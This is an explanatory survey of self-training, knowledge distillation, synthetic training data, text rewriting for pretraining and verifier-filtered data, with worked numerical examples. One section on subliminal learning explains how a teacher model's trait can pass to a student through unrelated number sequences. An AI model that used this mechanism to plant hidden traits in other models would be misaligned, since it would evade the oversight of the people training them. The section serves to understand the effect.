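In classification, the distribution of the inputs often gives information about where the boundary between classes lies, though in linear regression it gives none about the coefficients. Suppose two kinds of plant have leaf lengths clustered around 4 cm and 8 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A teacher trained on a few labelled leaves puts the boundary at 7.5 cm and mislabels 16% of the longer-leaved kind. A thousand unlabelled leaves would show an obvious gap around 6 cm. A student that trains on the teacher's labels, but must also give similar leaves the same label, will move the boundary into the gap and correct nearly all of the errors. If leaf lengths were spread evenly from 3 to 9 cm, there would be no gap to move the boundary into.

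Labels that a model assigns to new inputs are called pseudo-labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove when a student can correct them. Two images are neighbours if small changes, such as crops or slight distortions, can make them nearly the same. The theory makes two assumptions about the data:

- **Expansion.** Any small enough set of images in a class has a neighbourhood at least c times as probable as the set itself, where c is greater than 1.
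- **Separation.** Images in different classes are rarely neighbours.

The student fits the pseudo-labels, with a penalty for giving neighbours different labels. Suppose c is 4 and the teacher mislabels 5% of a class. The neighbourhood of those mistakes covers at least 20% of the class, so at least 15% of the class is correctly labelled and next to a mistake. The student can give these neighbours the same label by correcting the 5% or by mislabelling the 15% too. Correcting the 5% contradicts fewer pseudo-labels, and mislabelling the 15% would still leave neighbours with different labels at the edge of the larger mislabelled region.

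The assumptions fail if the teacher mislabels a whole subgroup that has no neighbours outside it. For example, if the teacher labels every husky a wolf and no photographs connect huskies to other dogs, the student will learn to label huskies as wolves too.

Expansion has to hold only for the full distribution of images, not for the training set, whose images are usually too far apart to be neighbours. To test whether this is realistic, Wei and colleagues searched the output of an image generator and found correctly classified neighbours close to misclassified images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a related guarantee for linear classifiers. Given a reasonable starting point and enough unlabelled examples, self-training reaches the true boundary with fewer labelled examples than training on labels alone needs.

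### Students that beat weaker teachers

A student can also do better when trained on a weak teacher's labels than on true ones. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) studies regressions with more coefficients than examples, in which the student picks the smallest coefficients that reproduce its training labels exactly.

A tiny example shows why true labels may not be best. The student has one training example and two coefficients to estimate. The first input is 3 or −3 and the second is 1 or −1, with random signs. The true coefficients are 1 and 0.3, and there is no noise. These are the student's average errors on new examples:

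| Teacher's coefficients | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 (the truth) | 0.33 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.27 |
| 1.10 and 0.04 (the best choice) | 0.20 |

The student has only one label, which isn't enough to separate the effects of the two inputs, so part of the weak input's effect ends up in the strong input's coefficient. A teacher that gives the weak input zero weight prevents this. The best teacher also has an inflated coefficient on the strong input, because the student's training will shrink it.

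Ildiz and colleagues find the same pattern with 500 coefficients and 200 examples. The best teacher amplifies the strong features and shrinks the weak ones, but labels from a teacher that only drops the weakest features also work better than true labels. They call a teacher with fewer features "weak", and offer this result as one explanation of why strong models can outperform the weaker models that supervise them. The student here does better even though it copies every label exactly, whereas in other theories a strong student avoids copying its teacher's mistakes.

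This has two limits. Building the best teacher requires the true coefficients, which someone must already know or have learned from other data. And when the strength of the features follows a power law, the better labels reduce the error without changing how quickly it falls as the number of examples grows.

### From linear models to deep networks

The ridge results apply without approximation when a developer trains only the last layer of a network, with squared error and a ridge penalty. They also apply to kernel ridge regression, which very wide networks approximate. Roy, Mukherjee and Patil (2026) extend them to rectified flow, an image generator that learns the velocities that turn noise into pictures, in *Optimal Self-Distillation for Rectified Flow via Linear Probing*. In one test, they scaled down a teacher's outputs until its pictures were badly degraded. Choosing ξ on validation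 data gave a negative value, which made the pictures recognisable again and cut the error on handwritten digits from 1.24 to 0.42. Scaling the outputs back up would presumably have worked too, so this is an easy case.

For networks trained in full, the evidence is mostly experimental. Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten rounds of pure distillation on image classifiers. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while test accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. Networks that stopped training early at the same training loss had different test accuracy from the distilled networks, which also fits the theory.

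One part of the ridge theorem holds for any pair of models. If a developer mixes their predictions, the squared error is still a quadratic function of the mixing weight ξ, so the best mixture is at least as good as either model. But training a deep network on mixed labels is not equivalent to mixing two networks' predictions, because a deep network's predictions are not linear in its training labels. The link between ξ and the penalty also no longer holds, so the rule for the sign of ξ no longer applies.

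Values of ξ above 1 can make a training target negative, which is a problem for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If the teacher gives the labelled class a probability of 0.3 and ξ is 1.5, the target for that class is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. A flexible network can then lower its loss without limit by pushing the probability of that class towards zero. Squared error does not have this problem, and the penalty on the weights prevented it in Das and Sanghavi's experiments.

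A large network may also fit its training labels exactly. Its predictions on those examples then match the labels, so training a student on them is the same as training it on the original data. Developers can avoid this by stopping the teacher's training early, regularising it more, or using new inputs.

Deep networks may also gain in a way that ridge regression cannot. Ridge regression has a single solution, but two networks with different random starting weights can learn to recognise the same object by different features. Pareek and colleagues describe a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which a student learns its teacher's features as well as its own, which gives it some of the benefit of averaging several networks.

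## What does a generator trained on other data contribute?

A generator trained on other data can give a learner information that the learner's own dataset lacks. For the same reason, an imputer who knows more than the analyst can make the analyst's estimate superefficient. But the generated examples also carry the generator's errors, and generating more examples does not remove those errors. Developers therefore need some real data to find out how much to trust the generated data.

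### Own data and outside data

The gains are limited when the generator has no outside data. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained four kinds of image generator on only the classifier's training set. They then added up to eight generated images per real image and tested four classifier architectures on six datasets, two of them medical. Accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the classifier that did worst on real images alone gained the most, while the best one gained little or lost accuracy.

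Ordinary altered copies, such as crops and flips, achieved most of the largest gains with the same amount of training. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the data, so adding images also lengthened the training, which may account for part of the improvement.

Kulynych and colleagues contrast this with generators that bring in outside knowledge. Text-to-image models often fail to follow parts of a prompt, largely because captions scraped from the web are short and leave out most of what a picture shows. Betker and colleagues fine-tuned a captioning model on curated, detailed descriptions and used it to write new captions for the training images. Image generators trained on these captions followed prompts much better. The pictures had not changed, so Kulynych and colleagues attribute the improvement to the knowledge the captioning model gained from the curated descriptions.

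A language model can also supply extra examples of a rare category of text. Timoneda (2025), in *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, worked with 1,200 sentences from European party manifestos, of which human coders had marked 151 as nostalgic. He kept 75 of the nostalgic sentences and had GPT-4o write 76 more. For each new sentence, he gave the model five real ones chosen at random and asked for the same underlying ideas in different words. A classifier trained on the mixture recognised nostalgia about as well as one trained on all 151 real sentences. In a second test, on speeches to foreign audiences, a classifier trained on 75 real speeches and 143 generated ones did as well as one trained on 218 real ones.

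With only 50 real texts, the classifier's validation scores were 2% to 4% too high. Timoneda explains that generated texts can resemble each other too closely, which makes them easy to classify.

### Generated images against the images behind them

Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, learned from LAION-2B, a collection of 2 billion captioned web images. By the data processing inequality, its pictures can't contain more information about the world than that collection, apart from what the prompts add. Yet some researchers had found that a model trained on its pictures could beat a model trained on all of LAION-2B. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that the two training sets differed in two ways. One was generated and the other was real, but the generated images were also made for the task, while the real ones were a general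 collection.

To separate the two, they searched LAION-2B for real images relevant to each task, using captions that named the class or a measure of similarity between images and text. They removed any that also appeared in the test sets and filtered the retrieved and generated images in the same way. Then they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on one set or the other. Finally, they trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, using the benchmark's own labelled photographs. These are the results for recognising types of aircraft:

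| Images used to fine-tune CLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

The generated images helped, but it took 500,000 of them to match 15,000 retrieved ones. CLIP still learned less from them about the individual aircraft. When it had to identify the types from their names alone, it scored 28.9% after training on the generated images and 39.5% after training on the retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

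Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five benchmarks. On some, including ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, fine-tuning on generated images could make CLIP worse. Geng and colleagues also cite earlier work that trained classifiers from scratch. In that work, retrieved images worked better when real training data were scarce, and the two did equally well on the full ImageNet dataset.

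Many of the generated aircraft had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. The images also contained artefacts, such as blurred edges. To test whether the artefacts alone explained the gap, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This left the content largely intact but introduced the generator's artefacts. Any amount of this processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, but even heavily processed photographs worked better than generated ones, so the wrong details mattered too.

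Retrieval is not always possible, since a generator's training data may be private or unavailable. It also does not always work better than generation. In a medical study that Geng and colleagues describe, generated images worked better than medical images retrieved from LAION. But the researchers had first adapted Stable Diffusion using real medical images, so the generator had information that the retrieved images lacked.

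*SynGallery* (2026) reports another exception, in recognizing individual paintings. It compares training on catalogue photographs with training on computer renders made from them, which show the paintings in a gallery from several viewpoints. Training on 12,403 renders gave a precision score of 73.47, compared with 67.18 for the same number of photographs. The renders probably help by showing how a flat picture looks from different positions. This is the same kind of outside knowledge as knowing that a rotated cat is still a cat, and it adds no facts about the paintings themselves.

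Newer generators can produce worse training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated training sets with 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each set had 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained classifiers on these images alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts gave only the class name, newer models generally produced worse training data, although they followed prompts better. Their images kept the overall shapes of objects but had less realistic textures and fine detail.

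Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the decline to a narrowing range of attractive pictures that misses much of the variety in real photographs. Detailed captions improved the results, but a language model wrote them by looking at the real training images, so a developer without real images couldn't do the same.

### How much weight generated data should get

A developer with both real and generated data can weight them differently. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, train the learner to minimise

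(1 − w) × average loss on real data + w × average loss on surrogate data,

where surrogate data are any data from a different source, including a generator, and w is their weight. Suppose the learner is estimating an average from n real values with variance 1, and m generated values with the same variance come from a distribution whose average is off by b. The generator never saw the n real values, so the two sources of noise are independent. The mean squared error is

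w²b² + w²/m + (1 − w)²/n.

The first term is the generator's bias, and the other two are sampling noise. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (1/n) / (b² + 1/m + 1/n).

As n grows, 1/n shrinks and so does the best weight. Here are the numbers for 10,000 generated values and a bias of 0.1:

| Real values | Best weight on generated data | Error, real data alone | Error, all values pooled equally | Error, best weight |
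|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.1000 | 0.0101 | 0.0092 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.0010 | 0.0084 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.00010 | 0.00255 | 0.00010 |

With 10 real values, almost any use of the generated data greatly reduces the error compared with using the real values alone. With 1,000, pooling everything equally makes the error eight times as large as with the real values alone, and even the best weight makes it only 9% smaller.

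At the best weight, the error is 1/(n + 99), so the 10,000 generated values reduce it as much as 99 more real ones would. An unlimited number of generated values would be equivalent to 1/b², or 100, real ones. Halving the bias would raise that limit to 400, so here improving the generator helps far more than drawing more values from it.

For learners that improve more slowly than an average does, Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law. It deals in excess error, meaning error above the lowest that any learner could achieve. Let R be the excess error after training on the real data alone and S the excess error after training on the surrogate data alone. With unlimited surrogate data, S would fall to S∞. If the excess error from real data shrinks like n^−β, then the mixture's excess error is approximately

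w²S∞ + [w²(S − S∞)^(1/β) + (1 − w)²R^(1/β)]^β.

With β = 1, this is the formula for the average. Suppose β is 0.5 and real data alone give an excess error of 10 percentage points. Surrogate data alone give 15, which would fall to 12 with unlimited surrogate data. The best weight is then about 0.39, and the predicted excess error is 8.0 points, so the surrogate data improve the result even though they are worse than the real data. A developer can measure R and S on small training runs and predict which mixtures are worth trying.

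The law fitted most of the combinations that Jain and colleagues tested. They mixed film reviews from one website with film reviews from another or with book reviews, and gene data from female cancer patients with data from male patients. The surrogates in these tests were real data from other sources, so the results are weak evidence about whether the law holds for a model's outputs.

Even irrelevant data can help if it is given the right weight. In a simulated regression with 500 coefficients, surrogate data lowered the error even though the coefficients that generated it were uncorrelated with the ones the learner was estimating. As in James and Stein's result, pulling many estimates slightly towards an arbitrary point reduces their total error.

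### Judging the gain needs real data

The best weight depends on the generator's bias, and a developer can measure that bias only against real data from the target population. As Kulynych and colleagues point out, developers often use generated data because they have too few real examples from some population, and without such examples they can't tell whether the generated data helped. A hospital might add generated patient records to its data and find that its model does better in cross-validation. If a second hospital with different patients then uses the model, the gain may disappear or turn into a loss, and the first hospital can't detect this from its own data.

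Testing takes less data than training, though. Kulynych and colleagues consider generated data a workable option for a developer who has hundreds of labelled examples from the target population but would need thousands to train on. With 400 test patients, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the developer could detect a 10-point gain but not a 1-point gain.

### Probabilities from a stronger teacher

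A stronger model can also label examples that the learner already has. As Menon and colleagues argued, training on the true class probabilities avoids the noise in single labels. In practice, the stronger model only estimates those probabilities, and the size of its errors determines how many ordinary labels each estimate is worth.

Suppose that 72% of the photographs with a certain appearance show cats. A student that estimates this share from k labelled photographs has a mean squared error of 0.72 × 0.28/k, or about 0.20/k. A teacher that gives a probability of 0.77 has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and the student would need about 80 labels to match it. An overconfident teacher that gives 0.99 has a squared error of 0.073, so the student needs only three labels to do better. Both teachers classify the photographs as cats, so they are equally accurate, but the first is far more useful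 for distillation.

*Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) gives a general bound on the student's error in terms of the mean squared difference between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones.

Ildiz and colleagues' finding that an imperfect teacher's labels can beat true ones applies when a regression has more coefficients than examples. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) explains that when there are more examples than coefficients, the best possible teacher is the true model, so distillation can't beat training on true labels.

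### Inherited mistakes

A student can average out its teacher's random mistakes but not its systematic ones. If a teacher mislabels 20% of images at random, and the student in effect takes a majority vote among 25 similar images, the vote is wrong less than once in 2,000 times. But if the mislabelled 20% are all of a few kinds that the teacher never learned to recognise, the 25 similar images all have the same wrong label. The student then learns that mistake, and more labels from the same teacher would not correct it.

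Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, derive a bound that separates the two kinds of error. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If each mistake counts as 1, the student's error rate on the real task is at most the sum of

- its error rate on the generated training examples
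- the distance between the real task and the generator's general output
- the distance between that output and the distribution of the generated training data, after prompting and filtering
- a sampling term, which is the gap between the student's error rate on the training examples and its error rate on the distribution they came from.

More generated data can shrink the sampling term but not the two distances. If the distances are 0.08 and 0.02, a student that makes no mistakes on unlimited generated data could still be wrong on 10% of real cases. But the bound can be far too pessimistic, because good prompts move the generated data away from the generator's general output and towards the task, which increases the second distance even as the data improve.

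Real labels can correct a teacher's systematic error if they include the kinds of example it gets wrong. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* adjusts the student's loss for the teacher's bias and uses cross-fitting, so that the teacher doesn't label examples it trained on. Prediction-powered inference uses the same two techniques.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also inherit traits that have no visible connection to its training examples. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they prompted a language model to act obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and made cat puns.

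A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. The teacher and the student both start with weights (0, 0).

1. The teacher learns to output 1 for the input (1, 0), which stands for the trait. Its weights become (1, 0).
2. The student never sees that input. It trains on the teacher's output for a different one, (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.6.
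3. The smallest change that lets the student match this output gives it weights (0.36, 0.48).
4. The student's output for the trait input has now risen from 0 to 0.36.

The result depends on the shared starting point. If the student had started from (0, 1), matching the teacher's output would have moved its response to the trait input from 0 to −0.12, away from the teacher's.

The same holds for one small training step in a large network. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and the matrix J contains the derivatives of the outputs on the training examples with respect to the weights. With squared error, the step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is the squared length of JΔ, which can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher. This argument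 assumes that the trait comes from a change in the teacher's weights. A prompt doesn't change the weights, but it may change the outputs in a similar way.

The argument gives the direction of the transfer but not its size, which seems to vary. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model from Google. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. It focuses on models with downloadable weights because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its own.

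## Why can rewriting text help a language model if it adds no facts?

Rewriting can help because a language model often fails to learn what a text implies, and a generator can use computation to state it explicitly. The data processing inequality doesn't account for this, because it assumes a learner with unlimited computation, which can work out everything the data imply. Suppose a company's files state on one page that Ana manages Ben, and fifty pages later that Ben manages Chloe. A sentence saying that Ana is two levels above Chloe adds no information by the inequality's measure, but a model trained without that sentence may be unable to give Chloe's position relative to Ana's.

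Rewriting may also help for the simpler reason that it can pass on outside information, as a stronger teacher model's labels do. The generator has usually trained on far more text than it is rewriting. Separating the two explanations requires a generator that has no information the learner lacks.

### What a limited learner can find

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, split the content of a dataset into two parts. Epiplexity is the structure that a learner with limited computing power can find and store. Time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to that learner. The formal definition goes like this:

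1. Take all programs P that can draw datasets and calculate the probability of any dataset within a time limit T.
2. Recording a dataset X with the help of P takes |P| bits for the program itself and log₂(1/P(X)) bits for the details that the program doesn't predict.
3. Let P\* be the program with the smallest expected total, |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].
4. The epiplexity of X is |P\*|, and its time-bounded entropy is E[log₂(1/P\*(X))].

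A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any program can. A million alternating zeros and ones have very little of either. If a cryptographic generator stretches 1,000 random bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is only 1,000 bits. But its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits if no fast program can tell the output from coin tosses. A short calculation can therefore create randomness for a learner with limited computation.

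It can also create structure, as Finzi and colleagues showed with cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule set each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They estimated epiplexity from the training runs, since a loss that keeps falling for a long time indicates that the model is still learning structure.

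| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Falls slowly throughout | Medium | High |

The first row fully determines the last one, so by Shannon's measure the last row adds zero bits under all three rules. Each rule can be written in only eight bits. Yet the models had a great deal to learn from rule 54, while equally long calculations with the other two rules produced output that was either trivial or unlearnable. Data generated by computation therefore doesn't always contain something a model can learn.

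Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on a particular task. They trained models on chess games with the final board written either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, probably because the model had to infer how the position arose. After further training on new tasks, the models trained with the board first were much better at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at chess puzzles. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not the task needs it. It does not measure truth, so a consistent set of false statements could score highly.

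### Writing out implied relations

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to teach a language model the contents of 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how they are related in that document, taking two or three at a time. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as in the original texts.

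They continued training Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on the generated text. The models then had to answer 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions without seeing the documents. Llama's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training repeatedly on the original texts instead left it below 39.5%, even though the researchers tuned the number of repetitions. Training on paraphrases worked better than repetition, but accuracy rose more slowly per additional token than with EntiGraph. The researchers stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens, so they did not compare the two methods at full size.

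Giving the original model relevant passages to consult raised its accuracy to 60.4%. EntiGraph training achieved about 80% of that gain, and doing both raised accuracy to 62.6%.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a model in which rewriting only rearranges what the source contains:

1. There are V entities. The source states the relation from one entity to another with probability p, independently for each ordered pair.
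2. The learner memorises the relations it reads and infers nothing further.
3. The generator picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated relations leading from the first to the second.
4. If it finds a chain, it writes down how the first entity relates to every other entity in the chain. Otherwise it writes nothing.

Suppose the source states three relations among four entities: A→B, B→C and C→D. If the generator picks A and D, it adds A→C and A→D. It can later add B→D, which brings the total to six of the twelve possible relations. No chain leads backwards, so it can never add D→A. A paraphrase would only repeat the three relations in the source.

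A source can imply far more than it states. With V = 100 entities and p = 0.03, the source states about 3% of all relations. In the large-V limit, chains can reach a share (1 − ρ)² of all relations, where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(pV(ρ − 1)). Here pV = 3 and ρ ≈ 0.06, so the source implies about 88% of the relations.

The learner's knowledge grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off once the generated text covers everything the source implies. Relations near the start of many chains appear early, while more remote ones take much longer. The resulting formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but it has several adjustable parameters and could fit many curves that rise and level off.

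GPT-4's own knowledge can't fully explain the learner's score of 56.2%, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the same questions without the documents. A better test, in Yang's (2026) doctoral thesis *Continually self-improving AI*, replaced GPT-4 as the generator with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of the same size and family as the learner. Each doubling of the generated text still raised accuracy by about as much as it had with GPT-4's text, although accuracy was lower throughout. With 334 million tokens, the learner again outscored GPT-4. Training on the small generator's paraphrases worked less well than training on its EntiGraph text.

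Most of the growth in accuracy seems to come from writing out relations, while the stronger generator adds a fairly constant amount. A more direct comparison would have the generator write about the same titles and entities without access to the documents, because any gain from that text would have to come from the generator's own knowledge.

The method also depends on the generator representing its source accurately. Yang reports a check of 150 sentences written by GPT-4, in which about half were matters of interpretation and the source supported 94% of the rest. The sources were mostly stories and journalism, and Yang warns that a complex research paper might lead to more errors.

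### Learning links between documents

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, dispense with the outside rewriter. Ordinary pre-training treats documents as unrelated, though a research paper and the program that implements it have a lot in common. Their method uses those connections:

1. Train a language model on the available documents, then find pairs of documents on similar subjects.
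2. Train the model further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Give it documents from the original collection and have it write new ones.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the real and generated documents together.

The researchers explain this by assuming that each pair of documents, d₁ and d₂, shares a hidden concept c. If the documents are independent given the concept, then P(d₂ | d₁) is the average of P(d₂ | c) over the concepts that d₁ suggests. To predict d₂ from d₁, the model therefore has to infer the concept behind d₁. A second model, trained in the ordinary way on the documents the first one generates, can then learn from those inferences.

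They compared the method with two others that used the same number of training tokens. One repeated the real documents about 20 times. The other had a much larger collection of real documents, as an approximate upper bound on what more data could achieve. These are the average accuracies on six sets of questions:

| Model size and training tokens | Real text repeated | Real and generated text | Much more real text | Share of the gap closed |
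|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 200 billion tokens | 47.66% | 49.98% | 53.20% | 42% |
| 3 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 55.35% | 56.19% | 57.08% | 49% |
| 6 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 58.29% | 59.61% | 60.55% | 58% |

The upper bound is meant to represent unlimited unique text, but its training data in the last two rows had only 482 billion unique tokens, so the model saw most of them about twice. A smaller test suggested that this repetition made little difference. The shares in those rows are uncertain because the gaps are only about two percentage points. On two of the six question sets, the 6-billion-weight model gained more from generated text than from the extra real text, but this is probably noise.

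In the smallest experiment, 15% of the generated documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real documents, and a quarter had little to do with the document that prompted them. In one case, the prompt was a forum thread about coffee in San Diego which complained that Café Lestat's staff couldn't make excellent espresso, but the generated article called the baristas there amazing. With more data and a larger model, the share with factual errors fell to 6.5%. The gains are net of any harm from these errors.

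Knowledge from a rewriting model probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the generator learned only from the same documents as the final model. The only component trained on other data was a small model that judged which documents were similar. Yang and colleagues suggest using the main model's own internal representations instead, and repeating the experiment that way would remove this outside influence. The comparison matches only the tokens in the final training run, so it doesn't count the computation used to pair documents and generate text.

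### Rephrased pages, generated textbooks and larger generators

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of different kinds of generated text, for which they trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights. They used Mistral 7B, an outside model, to rewrite web pages either in clear prose or as questions and answers. They also had it write textbook chapters from outlines based on web pages, which left much more of the content to Mistral.

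They measured how well the trained models predicted held-out text. Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages. But when there was plenty of data, a mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss as ordinary pages alone 5 to 10 times as fast. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not.

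In a finer search, the best share of clear-prose rewrites was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small experiments towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small experiments and rose with scale. Mixing rewrites with ordinary text may help because rewriting removes some of the variety of ordinary writing. *DataOrchestra* (2026) found that models trained only on rewritten pages usually improved on tests of knowledge but often did worse on tests of language understanding.

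Beyond a certain size, larger generators stop producing much better training data, which suggests that rewrites don't help mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge. Kang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B wrote better training data than the 3B version, but the 70B version was no better than the 8B one and was worse at clear prose. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a generator with 270 million weights was too small, but the benefit levelled off at about 1 billion. Generators with 12 or 27 billion weights were not worth the extra compute, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a similar plateau, but its generator with 1 billion weights was too weak to be useful.

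These results count against knowledge transfer as the main explanation, but they aren't conclusive. A larger generator may know more but write in a less useful style, and even the small generators had trained on far more text than the learners. The web pages in the study by Kang and colleagues were unfiltered, so some of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad pages. A fairer test would use well-filtered pages and a generator trained only on them.

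### A rewriter trained on the same text

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with both kinds of rewriter. Each rewriter turned educational web pages into tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations or lists of questions and answers.

The outside rewriter was SmolLM2, a small model trained on 11 trillion tokens, including special collections of mathematics and code. The researchers compared learners trained with the same number of weights and tokens. The table shows how many bits each model needs to encode one byte of various kinds of text, so lower is better:

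| Test text | Learner, web pages only | Learner, 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The improvement was greatest for code, where the rewriter had a large advantage over a learner trained only on web pages. For mathematics and code, the best training set eventually consisted entirely of rewrites. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this is due to SmolLM2's own training data, so here the rewrites probably did pass on outside knowledge.

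The learner trained with rewrites beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, which shows that a learner is not limited to its rewriter's ability. But the learner trained on web pages alone already beat the rewriter on six sources.

In the other experiment, the rewriter was the same size as the learner and had trained on the same 5 billion tokens of web text. Learners trained on the original text plus rewrites beat the best learners trained on the original text alone at every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion weights. For the largest, repeating the original text more than three times raised the loss, while adding rewrites lowered it. This is strong evidence that rewriting can help even when the rewriter is no more knowledgeable than the learner. People still chose the four rewriting formats, much as they choose how to rotate photographs when augmenting image data.

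The researchers also counted the compute needed for rewriting. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and rewriting takes about four. If 30% of the training tokens are rewrites by a model the same size as the one being trained, rewriting adds 0.3 × 4/6 = 20% to the training compute.

This experiment doesn't show whether the rewrites helped by stating what the text implied or only by varying its wording, as altered copies of a photograph help an image model. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* favours the second explanation in the case of rephrasing. Comparing plain paraphrases with text that spells out implied relations, both written by this same rewriter, would help separate the two. EntiGraph beat paraphrasing in a comparison of this kind, but its generator had trained on much more than the documents it was rewriting.

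## How does checking generated data change what it can teach?

Checking helps when the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Its decisions then add information that the generated answers lack, and a model trained on the accepted answers learns some of it. The model also learns from the verifier's mistakes, because wrong answers it accepts stay in the training data. A model can also improve by checking its own answers, but mainly by giving its most common answers even more often, whether they are right or wrong.

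### What the verifier has to add

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state the condition formally. Let X be the truth about the task, D the original data, S the external signal (here, the verdicts) and Z the trained model. Training computes Z from D, S and random numbers, so the data processing inequality applies to D and S together. Writing I for mutual information,

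I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D, S) = I(X; D) + I(X; S | D).

The last term is the information the verdicts add about the truth beyond what is already in the data. It is zero in a closed pipeline. When it is positive, it raises the limit on what the learner can learn, but the learner may not reach that limit.

Suppose a generator's answers are right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Someone who knows only the 60% figure has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. The verifier's verdict removes 0.39 bits of that uncertainty on average. A perfect verifier would remove all 0.97, and one that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would remove none.

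Proof checkers don't fit this condition neatly. The rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid, so a checker's verdict is new information only to a learner with limited computing power.

When training runs in rounds, the same argument gives I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ). With a fixed verifier, the last term can stay positive until the model has learned everything the verdicts reveal about X. If the verifier is computed from the current model alone, the last term is zero from the start.

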